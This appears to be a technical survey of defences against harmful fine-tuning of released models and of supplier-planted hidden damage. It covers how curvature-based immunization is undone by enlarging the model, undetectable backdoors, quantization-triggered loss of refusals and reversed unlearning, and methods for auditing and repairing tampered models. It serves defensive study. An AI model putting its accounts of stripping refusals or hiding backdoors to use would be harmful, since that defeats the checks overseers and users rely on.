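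They study an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. A model counts as immunized if its features greatly raise the condition number for the harmful task without raising it for the original task or making the model worse at that task. In linear models, the strength of this protection depends on the angles between the main directions in which the harmful and original data vary. If these directions coincide, no features can make training as slow as possible on the harmful task and as fast as possible on the original one. This could be a serious obstacle in language models, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping activations.

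A high condition number is also not enough. The usual argument that it slows training relies on an upper bound on the remaining error, and training can be much faster than that bound. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) proves a lower bound on the remaining loss for plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. This bound guarantees slow progress only if the condition number is high and the gradients stay small during training. The harmful loss therefore needs a plateau around the released weights. An attacker could try to cross the plateau with larger steps, but high curvature in other directions can make those steps unstable.

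The method, BECON, adds penalties for both properties to ordinary safety training. One penalizes how much a small step down the harmful gradient would lower the harmful loss. The others use the sizes of gradients on small batches as a proxy for the largest and smallest curvature, which would take more compute to calculate directly.

In one test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. The share of harmful answers was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the curvature penalties, 10.4% with the plateau penalty and 3.7% with both.

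BECON was much less effective against fine-tuning on harmful data alone. The share of harmful answers was 1% after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. With a learning rate ten times higher, the share reached 48% after five passes. Two of the earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise, also failed at higher learning rates, which independently supports the finding of Rosati and colleagues. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

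BECON leaves harmless fine-tuning mostly possible. Accuracy after fine-tuning was about the same on film reviews, four points higher on news topics and two points lower on mathematics. But the method retrains the model and changes its outputs. Before any fine-tuning, BECON lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC, a test of school science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

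### Why a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defender has raised the largest singular values to M, the attacker can reduce them to the kth root of M by making the model about k times larger, without changing its outputs. When M is a million, tripling the size reduces them to 100. The enlargement needed to reach a given value grows only with the logarithm of M, so the defender gains little by choosing ever larger multipliers.

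They measured this overhead on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, after deforming all its main layers. Restoring fast training required a model about 4 times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. With the ten million multiplier, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took almost three times as long. The extra memory and time might discourage a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group.

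The argument extends well beyond spectral deformation. In principle, a defender can slow gradient-based training in three ways: trap it in a poor local minimum, start it far from any good solution, or raise the curvature of the loss. Poor minima that training cannot escape are rare and hard to find, and a pretrained model is usually already close to a solution for the new task, so the defender is left with raising the curvature. The inputs to a network have limited size, and standard activations have limited slopes and curvature, so only the weight matrices can raise the loss curvature without limit. The attacker can then reduce the singular values of those matrices, regardless of how the defender enlarged them.

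The theorem shows that a linear amount of resources is always enough for an attack. An attack that needs less may exist, so the defender can't rely on an attacker needing that much. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that spectral deformation does not hide its changes and is not secure against someone who recognizes them.

The theorem also does not cover every defence that slows harmful training. The earlier defences the researchers examined had singular values similar to the original model's, with none above about 15. These defences seem to work by flattening the loss on particular data, as BECON's plateau does. The evidence against them comes from experiments.

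### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where someone is. A company that fine-tunes a published model for customer service may weaken its refusals without meaning to. Spectral deformation could prevent this, because ordinary training would visibly break the model. It could also stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that a flawed reward accidentally encourages.

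This protection would also prevent the company from fine-tuning the model for customer service, which is a serious drawback. Spectral deformation therefore suits models that their developers want people to run but not modify. A defence that blocked only harmful training would be far more useful. Rosati and colleagues suggest doing this by adapting the work of Zheng and colleagues to enlarge only the singular values that matter for harmful data.

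They regard controlling training speed as a dead end against determined attackers. Such attackers could also misuse the model without fine-tuning it, or train another model on its outputs. For security, they recommend research on methods that do not depend on training being difficult, such as hardware that checks what software is running and encryption that restricts what users can compute with the weights.

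## Deliberate hidden damage, and how an auditor could find it

A dishonest supplier can damage a model using the same freedom within a level set that a developer can use to protect it. By controlling the weights, the supplier can worsen a property that the loss does not measure, such as adversarial robustness, calibration or the refusal of harmful requests, without changing the reported loss. Such damage can also happen by accident, as when FGSM training suddenly destroys a network's resistance to stronger attacks.

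Sometimes the damage is present in the released model, so the right test would reveal it. In other cases it appears only after a later step, such as quantization. For example, in the toy model f = abx, rounding ruins the weights (a, b) = (10, 0.1) but not (1, 1). Both versions give the same outputs before rounding, so comparing those outputs could not reveal the difference.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

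Damage that affects very few inputs is the hardest to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering an application. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own set of applications, but random checks will rarely include inputs that trigger the backdoor.

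A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient procedure that only submits inputs and reads outputs can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. It is *white-box undetectable* if this remains true for an auditor who can also read all the weights. The main results are:

- Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist.
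- They also proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of shallow model built on random features, assuming that certain lattice and statistical problems are hard to solve.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that even unlimited computing power gives an auditor little advantage for deep networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and later layers that roughly preserve distances, while standard cryptographic assumptions keep others from exploiting the backdoor.
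- Researchers have also demonstrated language models that pass checks at full precision and misbehave once quantized, such as those on which Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, tested a defence.

These proofs also limit what robustness tests can establish. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in a network that resists all small changes to its inputs, no efficient test can distinguish the original network from the backdoored version, in which every input has a nearby input that causes an error.

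### What the proofs leave open for language models

None of these white-box proofs covers a transformer trained in the usual way, because they rely on random numbers that the training method draws and then leaves in the model, whereas an ordinary language model learns all its layers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe another white-box result that extends to some language models, using a cryptographic technique that conceals how a program works. But the technique is far from practical, and even the honest models in that proof must contain concealed programs.

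The black-box result applies to any classifier, but it gives no guarantee against an auditor who reads the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that helps defenders when an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples. If that training teaches the model to recognize triggers, the defender can run the same training on an equally large set of labelled examples and get a model that recognizes them too. So if the rule for what counts as a trigger is easy to install this way, the defender can reconstruct it. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this.

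The defender still has to obtain examples of triggers, which may be the harder problem. The proof also doesn't cover the most general version of the threat, in which attackers edit the weights directly. For ordinary large language models, nobody has proved that a supplier can hide damage from an auditor who has the weights, but auditors also have no known way to guarantee that a model is free of hidden damage.

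### Testing the version that will run

Damage that appears after quantization is often easy to find if someone tests the quantized model. Seo and colleagues used three published attacks to tamper with four models of between 1.5 and 3 billion weights. At full precision, the models meant to stop refusing harmful requests complied with between 0% and 15% of them. After quantization, they complied with between 78% and 92%, averaged over three number formats. These figures exclude one model that was already unsafe at full precision.

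An ordinary refusal test on the quantized model would have exposed all of these, but not other models in the study which, once quantized, inserted a brand name into their answers or refused harmless requests. An auditor therefore has to repeat all the tests on the quantized model, not just the refusal tests.

Each version in use needs its own full round of testing. A company that offers the same model in one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats needs three rounds, and it needs to test again if it later changes the format. Testing usually costs much less than training, but it is easy to skip when the supplier has already published good scores for the original model.

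### When quantization restores deleted knowledge

The same problem arises without an attacker in *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as the contents of copyrighted articles. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of a set of news articles. After 4-bit quantization, this rose to about 54%.

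The table gives scores for one unlearning method applied to LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The method raises the loss on the articles and penalizes changes to the model's outputs on other text. Higher scores mean more knowledge. SURE is an earlier method for keeping quantization from undoing unlearning.

| Version of the model | Knowledge of the deleted articles | Other knowledge |
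|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 bits | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles, 4 bits | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4 bits | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with the new method, 4 bits | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to sharpness. The loss that measures forgetting changes steeply around the unlearned weights, while the loss on other text is much flatter, so rounding the weights undoes the forgetting.

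A simpler explanation may be that rounding erased most of the small weight changes that unlearning made. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the format allows only multiples of 0.25, both values become 0.50. This would explain why, after quantization, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the quantized original on both measures. Sharpness alone doesn't explain such a close match, though the two explanations are compatible.

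The new method looks for weights that affect forgetting much more than they affect other knowledge. During training, it rounds the weight-matrix rows containing those weights in the same way as the later quantization will, so training has to find weights that preserve the forgetting after rounding. It also updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting, to protect the model's other knowledge.

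In the table, this brings the model's knowledge of the deleted articles slightly below that of a model retrained without them. The model keeps more of its other knowledge than with SURE, but still scores 7.6 points below the retrained model there. The method also helped, though less, with two other 4-bit quantization techniques, where scores on the deleted articles were about 37 and 38. A developer who uses it should still test the final version, because the training imitates only one way of rounding.

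### How large a weight change must be to alter an output

An auditor would not need to repeat every test if the later step changed the weights too little to affect the results. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how large a weight change must be to alter a given output.

When a layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix, changing its output by d requires a weight change of size at least ‖d‖/‖z‖. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5, so changing a single output by 1 requires a weight change of at least 0.2. The formula also works for a layer inside a deep network if one can calculate backwards from the desired final output to the output that layer would need. In a five-layer test network, the smallest change that could alter one prediction ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, depending on the layer. When Evans and Tanner trained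 each layer to alter the prediction, they never succeeded with a smaller change.

A second bound allows every layer to change at once. Let m be the input's logit margin, and let C limit how fast the logits change with the weights. A weight change Δ moves the vector of logits by at most C‖Δ‖. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it changes by at most √2·C‖Δ‖, and the prediction stays the same if

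‖Δ‖ < m/(√2·C).

They tried this on an image classifier that someone could make misbehave by *pruning* it (setting some of its weights to zero). For one image, the margin was 2.55 and C was about 564, so no weight change smaller than about 0.0032 could change the prediction. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is within the limit. The prediction didn't change until 17% of the weights were pruned, when the weight change was 0.091, almost 30 times the limit.

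The bound is therefore conservative, and an auditor would retest many models that turned out to be fine. It can also be too optimistic, because C is calculated from the slope at the original weights, and the slope may increase as the weights move. For the language model Phi-2, the researchers also had to approximate the exact formula, and they call the result a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

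Each calculation covers a single input and requires repeated passes through the network. It can show that a test result on a known input will still hold after compression, but it gives no information about a trigger the auditor has never seen.

### Stress tests withheld from the supplier

A supplier who knows the tests in advance can treat them as extra constraints and look for weights that pass them all. Many such weights usually exist, for the same reason that many weights have the same loss. An auditor should therefore hide some stress tests, and the data behind them, from the supplier.

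These tests need to cover each property separately, since good calibration, for instance, doesn't imply good robustness. They also need to be demanding, because a weak attack can make a collapse in robustness look like an improvement, as it did in Pan's experiments.

How many tests an auditor needs depends on how common the damage is. If it affects a share p of the inputs from which the auditor draws, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

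(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the damage affects 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have about a 5% chance of missing it. If it affects one input in a million, reaching the same 5% takes about three million tests. Random testing may never find a backdoor that requires a secret key. Withheld tests are therefore a good way to find a general loss of robustness or weaker refusals, but not a backdoor.

Running a few thousand tests takes little effort compared with writing them and keeping them secret. The tests also become less useful over repeated use, because the supplier learns something about their contents from every failure the auditor reports.

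### Why repair may work where detection cannot

An auditor may be able to repair a model without detecting whether it was tampered with, because repair only has to produce a good model in either case. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that such repair is sometimes possible even for undetectable backdoors.

Suppose the correct answers follow the rule y = 2x + 1. A supplier's model gives the right answer almost everywhere, but the supplier has secretly changed its output at x = 3. To find the correct answer at 3, the user can query the model at two random inputs instead, such as 5 and 8. The model outputs 11 and 17, and the line through these points gives the correct answer, 7, at x = 3. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against the occasional pair that includes a damaged input.

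With n inputs instead of one, the method samples two points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted region. The supplier can't target these points in advance, because damage widespread enough to affect them often would show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

This needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n, while fitting a new linear model would need at least on the order of n labelled examples. But it magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic version, to guarantee a final error of at most δ, the model's answers must usually be accurate to within δ/(20n), or δ/2,000 with 100 inputs.

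The method works only because the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, but they prove that no such method can help with every kind of data. If the answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest, so repairing the network takes about as much data as training it from scratch.

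Reading the weights does not remove this limit in general. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses a cryptographic construction to show that no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. For decision trees of reasonable size, however, defence is strictly easier than learning. No one has yet proved that an efficient defence exists for the tasks large language models perform.

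Simpler remedies also have limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their black-box backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can neutralize a backdoor, but only if the user knows roughly how much a trigger alters the input.

A client could instead verify the training. A supplier plants the white-box backdoors described earlier by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so supplying those numbers and checking every step would prevent them. But proving that training was honest takes the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. Verification also works only when the client specifies the training method, and many clients hire a supplier because they lack the expertise to do so.

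### Repair along a low-loss path

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, who found the robustness barrier between low-loss networks, also used low-loss paths to repair tampered image classifiers. Their method assumes the user has two tampered classifiers and a small set of clean images. The user trains a curve between the two networks to keep the loss on the clean images low, then picks a network near one end of the curve, where accuracy is highest. The user doesn't need to know whether the classifiers have a hidden behaviour or what it is.

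Before repair, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, then the attack's success rate, both in percent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data set and repair | 2,500 clean images | 250 clean images | 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, path | 88 / 1.1 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 |
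| SVHN, path | 96 / 2.5 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| SVHN, fine-tuning | 96 / 14 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |

With 2,500 clean images, the path removed nearly all of the hidden behaviour without reducing accuracy. With fewer images, it still removed most of the behaviour, but accuracy fell well below that of the original networks (85–87% on CIFAR-10 and 92–95% on SVHN), so the repair was no longer loss-neutral at any strict tolerance. Adding random noise to the weights instead ruined the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy and left the attack over 90% effective, so the direction in which the weights move matters.

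On CIFAR-10, the path's advantage over fine-tuning was mainly that it preserved accuracy better. On SVHN, it also removed far more of the hidden behaviour. The SVHN result resembles Lubana and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on clean images can leave a network's reliance on a spurious cue intact. A low clean loss doesn't guarantee that hidden behaviour will disappear along a path either, so the support for this repair comes from experiments.

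The repair also worked on networks whose weights an attacker had altered directly to misclassify chosen images. With 50 clean images, it removed all of these errors and kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while fine-tuning kept 82%. A user with only one suspect network can fine-tune a copy and connect it to the original.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to make every network along the path misbehave. The attacker could use the same training loss but didn't have the user's clean images, and the repair still worked. This result is some evidence for keeping clean data private, but an attacker with similar data or a different strategy might do better.

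All these tests used small image classifiers. For a large language model, the curve would require a third full set of weights besides the two at its ends, and the computation to train it. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) later combined low-loss paths with reordering of the hidden units. It proves that this method can raise an upper limit on the loss for tampered examples while preserving ordinary accuracy. The loss itself may not rise when the limit does, so this proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed either.

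### Repairing a quantized model

If the full-precision model behaves well, it can serve as a guide for repairing the quantized one. The method of Seo and colleagues, ReQOR, runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and records the input z to each layer. It then calculates how the layer's output would differ at full precision, which is (W − W_Q)z, where W holds the original weights and W_Q the quantized ones. If the columns of B are the directions in which these differences are largest, the repaired layer computes

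W_Qz + BBᵀ(W − W_Q)z.

This restores the original calculation in the chosen directions and leaves the rest quantized. It needs no training and no examples of the attack.

Restoring 32 directions per layer raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gigabytes, and restoring every direction seen in the differences raised it to 4.90, compared with 9.74 for the full-precision models. On one attack that earlier defences mostly failed to stop, the success rate fell from 68% to 7% with 32 directions and to 0.3% with all of them. In a test on another attack, restoring the 32 largest directions reduced the success rate from 76% to zero, while restoring 32 random ones reduced it only to 64%.

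ReQOR makes the quantized model behave more like the full-precision original, so it can't remove damage that the original already has. It was also less reliable against one attack that made the smallest model refuse harmless requests. After full repair, that model still refused 11% of them. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade ReQOR.
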